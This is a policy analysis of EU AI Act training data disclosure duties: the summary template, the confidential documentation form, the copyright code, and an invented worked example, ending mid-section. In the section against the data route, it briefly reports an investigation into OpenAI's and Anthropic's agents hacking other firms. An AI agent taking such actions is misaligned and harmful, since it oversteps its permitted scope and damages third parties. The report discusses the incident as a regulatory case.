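# Training Data Disclosure Duties and the Safety Oversight of Frontier AI Models

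## What are training data duties, and why might they matter for safety oversight?

Training data duties are legal obligations on AI developers to disclose what material they trained a model on, or to respect the rights of the people who own it. Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, every developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini) must publish a summary of the model's training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Legislators wrote these duties mainly for authors, publishers and other rightsholders whose work ends up in training sets. But a summary of training content also partly describes how a company built its model, which is a safety question too for the most capable models, usually called frontier models. It is not obvious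 whether duties written for rightsholders can help a safety regulator much.

### What goes into a model

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values that training then adjusts. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text (often with code, images and audio) through the model and slightly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe the usual approach as "throw everything in", meaning that developers take as much of the internet as they can. They say companies differ more in the data they use for narrower goals, such as making a model safe or fitting it to users' preferences.

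Much of that narrower work happens in fine-tuning, where the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen collection, such as questions paired with good answers written by paid workers. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant and teaches it to decline some requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores come from a human rater, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The word "data" fits less well here, because the developer supplies tasks and scoring rules while the model writes most of the text it learns from. Synthetic data, meaning material generated by an AI model, can appear at any stage.

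*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI companies make public, reports that attention is shifting from pre-training on the internet to methods like reinforcement learning. A duty written for scraped web pages may therefore miss a growing part of what makes a frontier model capable, even though the EU's template for the summary also covers synthetic data.

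Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, a proposal for that template from a company that hosts open models and datasets, separates how a developer obtained a dataset (from the open web, under licence, from data workers, or from its own users) and what the developer used it for (pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation, or safety work). Copyright holders care mostly about how the data was obtained, while people worried about dangerous capabilities would usually want to know how it was used.

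### Why developers stopped describing it

Developers used to describe their training data more openly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, blame the "AI race", in which companies became secretive to keep an advantage over competitors and to avoid liability. This is their interpretation of the companies' motives, not an admission by any developer. Open Future's *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* (2024) similarly says that opacity shields companies from scrutiny and competition.

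The concern about liability is plausible, since Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Discussing AB 2013, California's training data law, Shen and colleagues explain that honest disclosure makes a lawsuit more likely, so a developer that faces only a small penalty for silence may rationally stay silent. Publishing a model's weights does not disclose its training data either. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, yet Shen and colleagues point out that little is known about the data that gave it its skill at mathematics and coding.

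The average score on the transparency index, a rough measure of this trend, rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque topics. Even in 2024, transparency about data sourcing averaged only 32%, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Some of the fall in 2025 is probably due to changes in the index, since Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. But they also found cases where a company no longer disclosed information it had published in 2024.

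### Two layers of duties

The AI Act answers this secrecy with two layers of obligation. It calls the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market the model's provider, and Article 53 binds every provider of a general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on provider obligations, a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. The text of the provision, in the European Commission's *Article 53* entry of its online edition of the Act, lists four duties:

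- to keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request;
- to inform the companies that build products on the model about its capabilities and limits;
- to have a copyright policy;
- to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on an official template.

Providers that release a model's weights under a genuinely open licence are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, so these two duties, which legislators wrote for rightsholders, apply to more providers than the documentation duties do.

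The upper layer covers models with systemic risk, which the Act treats as among the most capable. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this layer if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for the lower layer, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure. Providers of these models have all the duties in Article 53 and four more under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 55 does not mention training data or copyright.

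The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises both layers. The voluntary 2025 Code of Practice gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and its safety and security chapter is for those whose models carry systemic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how such recent rules would affect companies' risk management or actual harm.

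Both layers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, did not start until 2 August 2026. Until then, the AI Office could talk to providers but not compel them. Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began, so a company can still lawfully offer an older model without a public training summary.

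Safety is not among the stated purposes of the summary, so any safety benefit would be a by-product. According to Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary is meant to help "parties with legitimate interests" exercise and enforce their rights (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summary lists copyright, data protection, consumer protection, non-discrimination and freedom of science. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by Open Future, one of the campaigners that influenced the template, has a similar list that adds fair competition but also omits safety.

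### The foothold argument

The foothold argument is that data duties can support wider safety oversight, although nobody wrote them for that purpose. It is divided here into a legal, an informational and an institutional claim, because any one of them could be false while the other two hold. The name and the division are this report's own, and the argument is reconstructed from writers who were mostly addressing other questions.

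The legal claim is that training data duties give regulators powers that reach beyond copyright. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) is the closest published statement of this claim. It describes the request for information, a formal demand for documents that can cover training summaries and much else, as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot check compliance with Article 53 or Article 55 without reliable information about how companies trained their models. If the answers fall short, the Commission can go on to evaluate the model itself. A question about a thin training summary could therefore end with experts testing the model. Christoph does not draw that conclusion; it is inferred here, and it depends on what the Act allows the Commission to ask for and why. A good test of the claim is whether the AI Office would have the same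 powers over the same model without the data duties.

The informational claim, that data disclosures provide evidence about how dangerous a model is, has the most supporters. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) criticises rules that sort models by size and argues that governance should start from the relationship between datasets and capabilities. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) concentrates on training data that may contribute to dangerous capabilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) sets out a specific mechanism in which companies that train on especially sensitive kinds of data would have to report it, triggering an evaluation of what the model can do. A model specialised for biological research might face stricter requirements than others. The same paper questions how far this approach can go, since developers who can generate synthetic data depend less on any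 particular source.

These proposals go further than the AI Act, which requires developers to publish only a summary of their training data. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* argues that direct access to datasets lets outsiders check whether a developer's safety measures work. Shen and colleagues rank levels of data access from written descriptions, through yes-or-no queries about single items and samples, up to the full dataset, and a public training summary sits at the bottom of this scale. Evidence that datasets are informative therefore does not show that summaries are. Shen and colleagues also doubt that data alone determines how a model behaves, because a developer can correct for a flawed dataset later in training. Their worked example is bias, but they also mention dangerous answers.

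The institutional claim is that enforcing data duties gives the regulator records, staff and routines that it can later use for safety supervision. None of these writers puts it quite this way. Christoph comes close in suggesting that requests to every signatory of the Code would create "a routine supervisory baseline" and expose gaps early, but has compliance with the whole Code in mind. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office launched complaint and whistleblower tools and appointed a scientific adviser for model testing alongside its first formal requests in August 2026. Mätzler does not link these measures to the data duties in particular, and the direct safety duties would have called for most of them anyway.

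### The case against the data route

The contrary view starts from that last difficulty. Europe already has direct safety duties for the models that matter most. An official who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen can ask for the provider's tests under Article 55 instead of guessing from a list of scraped websites. Officials were using these duties before the Commission could fine anyone. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has received information since 2025 and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 after their agents hacked other firms. The concern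 was what the agents did, and the data duties played no visible part. Some lawyers dispute that the Act covers such cases, so the direct duties may also have gaps.

The objection that training data duties duplicate safety duties is weaker for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. Article 55 does not apply to these models, and their public training summaries may be one of the few ways outsiders ever learn how they were made. Frontier models are subject to both sets of duties, so for them the data duties are redundant unless they provide something the safety duties do not.

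Enforcing training data duties could also harm safety oversight by taking up staff time. The unit about to receive the new powers had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030. Officials checking lists of web domains have less time to evaluate models. Shen and colleagues warn that enforcing disclosure can draw resources away from tackling worse practices, though they are discussing disclosure rules in general and do not compare Article 53 with Article 55. Christoph adds that the framework may produce paperwork with no usable safety information. Blankvoort and colleagues fear the opposite problem, that the AI Office will prioritize other obligations and neglect the summaries, which would leave very little basis for the institutional claim.

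The duties may also be too weak even for their original purpose. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of copyright rules for AI, finds that transparency provisions consistently require less disclosure than enforcement would need. If a rightsholder cannot enforce a copyright with the disclosed information, it is unlikely to be enough for a safety regulator, who needs more, and more unusual, information. Like the foothold argument, this contrary view is a reconstruction. The Commission was describing its own work, and the other authors were criticising disclosure rules or their enforcement. None of them was replying to the claim that data duties could serve safety.

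## What must a developer disclose, and to whom?

The AI Act gives different audiences different amounts of information about a model. Anyone can read the public training summary. Companies that build products on the model, which the Act calls downstream providers, receive a short technical description. The AI Office can request a longer confidential record, and national authorities can obtain a less detailed version of it through the AI Office. Developers do not have to publish their copyright policy. Most of what would help a safety regulator is in the confidential record, which developers owe under their documentation duties rather than under the summary and copyright policy duties that legislators wrote for rightsholders.

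### The public training summary

Every provider must fill in the template that the European Commission published on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. It excludes material that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on it. The provider must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model to the public. If it later trains the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

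Under the heading of freedom of science, the notice includes a purpose close to safety. The Commission expects that researchers could use summaries to evaluate "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". This expectation concerns outside researchers and gives the AI Office no task.

In the first part of the template, the provider identifies itself and the model, lists the model's versions, gives the date of its EU release and, if it built the model by modifying someone else's, names the original. A company that modifies an existing model describes only the data it added. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, so a company can change how a model behaves without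 having to provide a summary.

The provider then ticks which types of data it used (text, images, audio or video, which the template calls modalities) and a size range for each:

| Type of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
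| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

The provider ticks a range for the amount of text in its training data, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and the highest has no upper limit. Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, is in the highest range with 17 trillion tokens, a figure its developer volunteered in the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Most frontier language models are probably in that range too, so readers learn little about any of them from the tick. The provider also describes the kinds of content and the languages in the data, and gives the date of the newest material.

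The second part of the template covers data sources and requires the most detail about publicly available datasets. The provider must name and link to every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A general description is enough for smaller public datasets. Snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, count as public datasets, so a provider that gets its web text from Common Crawl names the snapshot and does not have to list the websites in it.

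Providers have to disclose much less about licensed data. A provider states whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders and ticks the types of data involved, without naming the licensors. The European Commission reasons that these rightsholders already know about the use of their data because they are parties to the contracts. That makes sense if the summary exists to inform rightsholders, but it doesn't help an outsider find out whether a model was trained on, say, a chemistry publisher's archive. For other private datasets, such as those bought from data brokers, the provider must name the datasets only if they are already publicly known. Otherwise it describes their type, nature and language in general terms.

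The provider states whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on user data from its other products, and describes those products. It can leave out customers' data that it used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

The section on synthetic data covers training directly on the output of another AI model, including distillation, where one model learns to imitate another, and reinforcement learning in which a second model does the scoring. If the model that generated the data is on the market, the provider names it. If that model is not on the market, for example because the company has never released it, the provider gives some information about it, including a general description of its training data where rightsholders or others need one. The provider does not have to disclose how much synthetic data it used.

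The last category covers everything else, including digitised books, data labelled by paid workers and human feedback. Some of the newest training methods seem to belong here. In reinforcement learning scored by automatic tests, for example, a model learns from its own output rather than another model's, so the section on synthetic data does not clearly apply. If this training falls under the last category instead, a developer could describe months of it in a sentence or two.

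The final part of the template covers two kinds of data processing, one of which is respecting copyright opt-outs. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. The provider describes how it detects and follows these reservations.

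The template also requires the provider to describe in general terms how it removes illegal content, for example with blocklists, keyword searches or classifiers (models that sort text into categories). The Commission has in mind child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. A developer worried about dangerous capabilities might also filter out lawful material, such as published papers on modifying viruses, but no mandatory field covers that. The template also expressly excludes how a developer selects data to increase a model's capabilities, which is among the things a safety regulator would most like to know.

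To protect trade secrets, the Commission chose not to require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources. Under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has produced a summary and a copyright policy, but does not assess the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

### The list of websites

The most detailed part of the template covers data that the provider crawled or had someone crawl for it. A crawler is a program that moves through the web and copies pages. The provider must name its crawlers and describe their purpose, when they collected data and how they behaved, including whether they respected paywalls. It must also list the top 10% of domain names it crawled and used for training, ranked by the size of the content it took from each.

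Small and medium-sized enterprises must list the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is lower. If a crawl covered 2 million domains, a large company would have to list 200,000 and a small one only 1,000. The 5% limit applies only to small firms that crawled fewer than 20,000 domains, which is very few for training a general-purpose model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, defines these enterprises using a 2003 Commission recommendation, whose limits include fewer than 250 staff.

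It is unclear how to apply the 10% rule. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article for the news service MLex, reported doubts about whether providers should rank domains separately for each type of data or all together, and about how to measure size. *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, raises the same problem about size, which could mean file size, number of tokens or something else.

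These choices can change the list a great deal. Suppose a company crawled 950,000 sites that contain only text and 50,000 that contain only video, and must list 100,000 domains. If it ranks them together by file size, the video sites could fill half the list because video files are much larger, leaving room for only 50,000 text sites. If it ranks each type separately, it lists 95,000 text sites and 5,000 video sites. Under the template, the ranking should be done "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", which favours the second method but doesn't require it. An earlier proposal specified the top 10% for each type of data, according to Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*.

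Bertuzzi warned that the vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less, and reported that the European Commission was preparing further guidance. The Commission's FAQ on the template repeats the 10% rule but does not settle either question.

Even a complete list would be coarse, because it would name only domains, such as "example.com". A domain can hold millions of pages, and a reader who finds a large archive of scientific papers on the list cannot tell which papers the developer used. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they crawled a domain that is not on the list.

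The 10% rule and the 3% rule for public datasets both select by size. This works reasonably well for copyright, since the largest sources tend to contain the most protected works, but is less useful for safety. A small specialised collection could contribute more to a dangerous capability than a very large collection of news articles, and providers may leave small collections unnamed.

### The confidential record

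The Code of Practice provides a standard form for the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the Code's transparency chapter, include this Model Documentation Form, which also marks who may see each item. Downstream providers receive their items without having to ask. The AI Office receives its items only if it requests them, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. The fields on data and computing power, together with the size of the model, are as follows:

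| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of data | yes | yes | yes |
| Provenance (tick boxes for crawled, public, private, user, synthetic and other data) | yes | yes | yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | yes | yes | no |
| Amount of data | to two significant figures | to one significant figure | no |
| Scope and main characteristics | yes | yes | no |
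| Curation, such as cleaning and filtering | yes | yes | yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | yes | yes | no |
| Measures to detect bias | yes | yes | no |
| Length of training | in days, and in days of chip use | a range | no |
| Computing power used in training | to two significant figures | order of magnitude | no |
| How the provider measured computing power | yes | yes | no |
| Number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) | to two significant figures | a range | a range |

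Providers must keep the documentation up to date and retain earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also check its quality and protect it against unintended changes. Downstream providers can ask for more information if they need it to understand the model or to comply with the Act, and the model's provider should normally answer within 14 days.

Using the form is optional, even for companies that signed the Code, as long as they document the same information. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that have not signed the transparency chapter are still legally required to document their models, but must show their compliance in another way. In EU law,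 that would usually be through a harmonised technical standard. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

This record is probably more useful to a safety regulator than the public summary, partly because it includes the computing power used in training, which the public template has no field for. Two significant figures are enough to show which side of the systemic-risk threshold a model is on, unless it is very close.

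Besides the fields in the table, the record describes the main stages of training and what the provider designed the model to optimise for, in a recommended 400 words, and explains the key design choices in another 200. It also describes how the provider generated synthetic data and with which models. An official who learns that a company selected large numbers of laboratory protocols, or devoted much of the training to hacking exercises, would have a better idea of which tests to run. Unlike the public summary, the form also covers testing data, which could help an official judge whether a model did well on a safety test because it had been trained on the questions.

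Officials who receive the record must protect trade secrets, so a provider has less excuse to be vague than in a public document that its competitors can read. Under the ten-year rule, the AI Office can also request the documentation of a model version that causes harm years after its release.

The record is still limited, because most answers are general descriptions of 200 to 400 words and the form contains none of the data itself. The field on unsuitable sources gives illegal content, sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and unlawfully processed personal data as examples. The list is open-ended, so a provider could include material useful for making weapons, but the form does not prompt it to. The AI Office must also state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for items that are strictly necessary for its tasks. It sent its first formal requests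 on 24 August 2026, and Mätzler infers from them that it expects providers to have their documentation already drafted.

This weakens the foothold argument in one respect, because the documentation duty would produce nearly the same confidential record even if the Act required no copyright policy or public summary. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep further documentation under the Code's safety and security chapter, and that requirement does not depend on copyright either. The public summary can, however, give the AI Office a reason to request information. For instance, if a company reports synthetic data from an unreleased model, the Office can request the part of the record that explains how the company made and used that data.

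### The copyright policy

The Code's copyright chapter (available at artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives signatories five measures for showing that they have an adequate copyright policy. Following them does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which is still for the courts to decide.

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to write the policy down in a single document, keep it up to date, carry it out and make particular people responsible for it. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary but does not require it.

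Under Measure 1.2, signatories commit that their crawlers will not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They also commit to exclude websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. An EU website is to collect links to the official lists of these sites.

Under Measure 1.3, a signatory's crawlers must follow robots.txt, a file in which a website states which crawlers may copy which pages. Signatories must also follow other machine-readable opt-outs if a standards body has adopted them or if they are technically workable and widely used by rightsholders. They must also publish information about their crawlers and give rightsholders a way to receive automatic updates. The Code encourages companies that run search engines to ensure that opting out of AI training does not hurt a site in their search results.

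The measure applies to opt-outs in place at the time of crawling, so a site that opts out later may already be in the training data. The Swiss National AI Institute, which has not signed the Code, went further with Apertus. If a website had opted out by January 2025, the institute removed its pages from crawls going back to 2013.

Under Measure 1.4, signatories take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and forbid infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation is enough. One example of a technical step comes from Apertus, whose developer left out roughly every fiftieth token from what the model had to predict during training, so that it could not learn long passages word for word.

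Measure 1.5 requires signatories to give rightsholders a contact point and a way to submit complaints electronically. Signatories must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is plainly unfounded or repeats an earlier one by the same rightsholder.

None of these measures concerns dangerous capabilities, so their value for safety would be indirect. A company cannot reliably follow opt-outs or answer complaints unless it knows which sites it crawled and when, and records of this would also make it easier to answer a safety regulator's questions about its data. But the chapter does not require signatories to keep a full record of what they crawled, so this benefit depends on how each company chooses to comply.

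### What open-weight developers still owe

Article 53(2) exempts open-source models without systemic risk from the two documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence that forbids modification or redistribution does not qualify, even if anyone can download the weights. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary because, according to *Recital 104*, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. For most open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold, these are the main duties left. Their developers also have a general duty under Article 53(3) to cooperate with the authorities,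 but they do not have to prepare a Model Documentation Form or anything like it.

The AI Office can download an exempt model, test it, and see its size and architecture, but the public summary may be the only official description of its training data. Some developers publish much more than they must. Apertus's developer links to a full list of the model's pre-training datasets and to much of the code used to prepare them.

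The missing documentation matters more for safety if models below the threshold can also have dangerous capabilities, which is plausible for specialised models. A fairly small model trained on selected biological data, for example, could be more dangerous in that one area than a much larger general model. Such a model might not count as general-purpose under the Act, in which case its developer would not owe even the summary.

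### A worked example

Suppose an invented company, Fernhill AI, releases a closed text model called Fernhill-1, trained on 12 trillion tokens. Fernhill is too large for the lighter rules and has signed the Code. Its engineers know that the data consisted of:

- 6 trillion tokens from 40 public datasets, including a web dataset of 5 trillion, a code dataset of 700 billion and a collection of biology papers of 20 billion;
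- 3.5 trillion tokens from its own crawl of 2 million domains;
- 1.7 trillion tokens of synthetic text from an unreleased Fernhill model;
- 400 billion tokens under licence from publishers;
- 200 billion tokens from conversations with users;
- 100 billion tokens from a data broker;
- 100 billion tokens of answers and ratings from paid workers.

A reasonably careful public summary could look like this:

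| Template field | Fernhill's entry |
|---|---|
| Provider and model | Fernhill AI, Fernhill-1, released in the EU in September 2026; not based on another model |
| Type and size of data | Text, more than 10 trillion tokens |
| Content and languages | Web pages, source code, scientific text, news and books; mostly English, with all official EU languages |
| Newest data | May 2026 |
| Public datasets | Names and links for the web dataset and the code dataset; "various smaller educational and scientific collections" |
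| Licensed data | Yes, text |
| Other private data | Not publicly known; "multilingual text, partly protected by copyright" |
| Crawled data | FernBot, January 2024 to May 2026; general web pages, forums and news; respects paywalls; a file with 200,000 domains |
| User data | Yes, text from the Fernhill chat assistant |
| Synthetic data | Yes, text, from an unreleased Fernhill model trained on similar sources |
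| Other sources | Answers and ratings by paid workers |
| Opt-outs | Signatory of the Code; follows robots.txt |
| Illegal content | Blocklists and an automatic classifier |

The public datasets add up to 6 trillion tokens, so Fernhill must name only those above 3% of that, or 180 billion tokens. The biology collection is far below this line and disappears into the "smaller educational and scientific collections". Fernhill has followed the template and hidden nothing that it had to disclose. A reader still does not know:

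- whether Fernhill used 12 trillion tokens or 40 trillion;
- how much came from each source, since the synthetic data would get the same "yes" at 1% of the total as at 50%;
- which biology papers are in the data, or that there is a separate collection of them at all;
- who the licensors and the data broker are;
- which other 1.8 million domains Fernhill crawled, and which pages it took from any of them;
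- which data it used at which stage of training, and which data it repeated to strengthen a particular skill;
- whether it removed lawful but hazardous material;
- what tasks it used for reinforcement learning, if any;
- how large the model is and how much computing power its training took.

Real summaries can contain less than this. The Swiss National AI Institute ticked "yes" for both crawlers and synthetic data in its summary for Apertus 1.5, but did not name the crawlers, list any domains or identify the models that generated the data.

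The last gap on the list affects which duties apply to Fernhill. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Fernhill-1 would have taken about 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^24 operations with 100 billion parameters, which is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, but about 1.4 × 10^25 with 200 billion, which is above it. Fernhill's public summary would be the same in both cases.

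The Model Documentation Form would give the AI Office the number of tokens, the number of parameters and the computing power. It would also include a few hundred words on how Fernhill selected its data and generated the synthetic text. It would not necessarily reveal the biology collection, because Fernhill could fill in every field while describing the scope of its data as "web, code, science and news". The AI Office would have to ask a more specific question to find out about the collection.

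## How did industry and rightsholders shape the duties?

Between 2023 and 2025, legislators, officials and outside experts made the choices that let Fernhill leave so much out of its summary, while AI companies and rightsholders lobbied them from opposite sides. Companies won looser wording in many places, and did better on the voluntary Code than on the binding template. Several of the dropped details would have mattered more to a safety regulator than to an author.

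### From copyrighted works to all training content

The European Parliament added the disclosure duty to the Commission's AI Act proposal when it adopted its position in June 2023. An early wording would have required providers to publish "a summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* called this requirement "impossible to comply with". Parliament's later text, quoted by the law firm Freshfields, would have required a "sufficiently detailed summary" but still covered only copyrighted data.

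The December 2023 compromise replaced the summary Parliament had proposed with one of "the content used for training". Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* welcomed the change because providers would no longer have to separate protected works from public-domain material and apply a different standard to each, an approach it considered unworkable. The change also made the summary more useful for safety, although nobody seems to have argued for it on that ground. Parliament's wording would have let a provider leave out public-domain scientific reports and probably much of its synthetic text.

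The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed". Both sides can quote Recital 107, under which the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take "due account" of trade secrets. When the AI Office (2025) presented its plans for the template, it repeated the preference for breadth over technical detail and added that the template should be simple. Hugging Face read the same recital as requiring consideration for trade secrets "but not an absolute deference". According to CSPLA (2024), the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, the ministry set up a task force to propose its own template before Brussels had decided.

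### Four versions of the copyright measures

Independent experts wrote the Code, and hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners commented on each draft. The table follows four measures from *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024) through *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, March 2025) to the final copyright chapter (July 2025).

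| Measure | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract | "assurances" from the supplier, a check that they are plausible and, failing that, a look at "random samples" | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" on whether the supplier's crawlers followed robots.txt | no measure |
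| Piracy sites | "reasonable measures" to exclude them, for example those on a Commission watch list | "reasonable and proportionate measures" to exclude "widely known" ones | "reasonable efforts" to exclude those that European courts or authorities recognise | a plain commitment "to exclude" those that European courts or authorities recognise |
| Publication of the copyright policy | only the parts on opt-outs and crawlers | a summary of the policy, plus details of opt-outs and crawlers | a summary is "encouraged"; "reasonable measures" to inform rightsholders about crawlers | a summary is "encouraged"; crawler details must be public, with automatic updates |
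| Complaints | signatories are "encouraged" to accept them | signatories must accept complaints about "unauthorised use" of works, unless they are small firms | only complaints about breaches of the Code, with no duty to resolve them | the same scope, but signatories must act "in a diligent, non-arbitrary manner" |

The commitment on third-party data was strongest in the December 2024 draft and was later dropped. Fernhill bought 100 billion tokens from a data broker. Under the December draft, it would have asked the broker for assurances about copyright, judged whether they were believable, and examined samples if they were not good enough. Under the March draft, it could have looked at the broker's website to check how its crawlers behaved. EANA, an alliance of European news agencies, objected that companies could now rely on "self-serving declarations" from suppliers. The final Code requires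 no check, though copyright law still applies to the data. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry also criticised this gap.

A company that has to inspect the datasets it buys and record what it finds is better able to answer a regulator's questions about them, although staff sampling a dataset for copyright problems would not be looking for virology protocols.

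The final version of the piracy measure drops the words "reasonable efforts" and a condition in the December and March drafts that a site must have no substantial legitimate uses. It still covers only sites that a court or authority has recognised as infringing, a limit that Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* criticised in March. The Swedish group argued that court proceedings are so slow that companies could take almost anything from newer pirate sites in the meantime. The measure also applies only to crawling, so it does not cover a company that downloads a ready-made archive of pirated books. Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* cites Meta as a documented case that the measure would miss.

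The March draft also removed the separate performance indicators that accompanied every measure in the December draft. The indicators required records such as a list of the piracy sites a company had excluded, the assurances it had obtained and earlier versions of its copyright policy. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* notes that the March draft kept some of the indicators within the measures and dropped others. The European Commission described the March text as keeping the core measures "in a simplified and clearer form", while Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI copyright measures further diluted in EU code of practice*, reported that it weakened them further. Both descriptions are fair, because the draft cut eleven measures to six and is easier to follow, but it would have left the AI Office with fewer records to request.

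The biggest loss for safety oversight came earlier and attracted less attention, when the copyright section of the December 2024 draft omitted Sub-Measure 5.4 of the November draft. That sub-measure committed signatories to give the AI Office, on request, information about the data sources they used for training and testing and about their permission to use protected content. Because open-source developers have no exemption from the copyright rules, it would have given the AI Office a record of data sources even for open-weight models whose developers owe no technical documentation.

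It is hard to say how much of this was due to industry. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to delete the December draft's measures on third-party datasets and on lawful access to content. The March draft replaced both with weaker commitments. But *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights and the public domain, also objected to the measure on lawful access, arguing that it went beyond EU copyright law. It reports that rightsholders disliked the same measure for the opposite reason, because "reasonable and proportionate efforts" sounded like less than the law already required.

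### What the confidential record lost

The drafters also trimmed the technical documentation. In December 2024, the list of items for the AI Office included:

- the share of the data that came from each source;
- the companies that managed data workers, with the number and location of those workers;
- the name of each crawler's operator and the period in which it collected data;
- any methods for dealing with "other types of potentially harmful data", beyond sexual abuse material, personal data, bias and copyrighted works.

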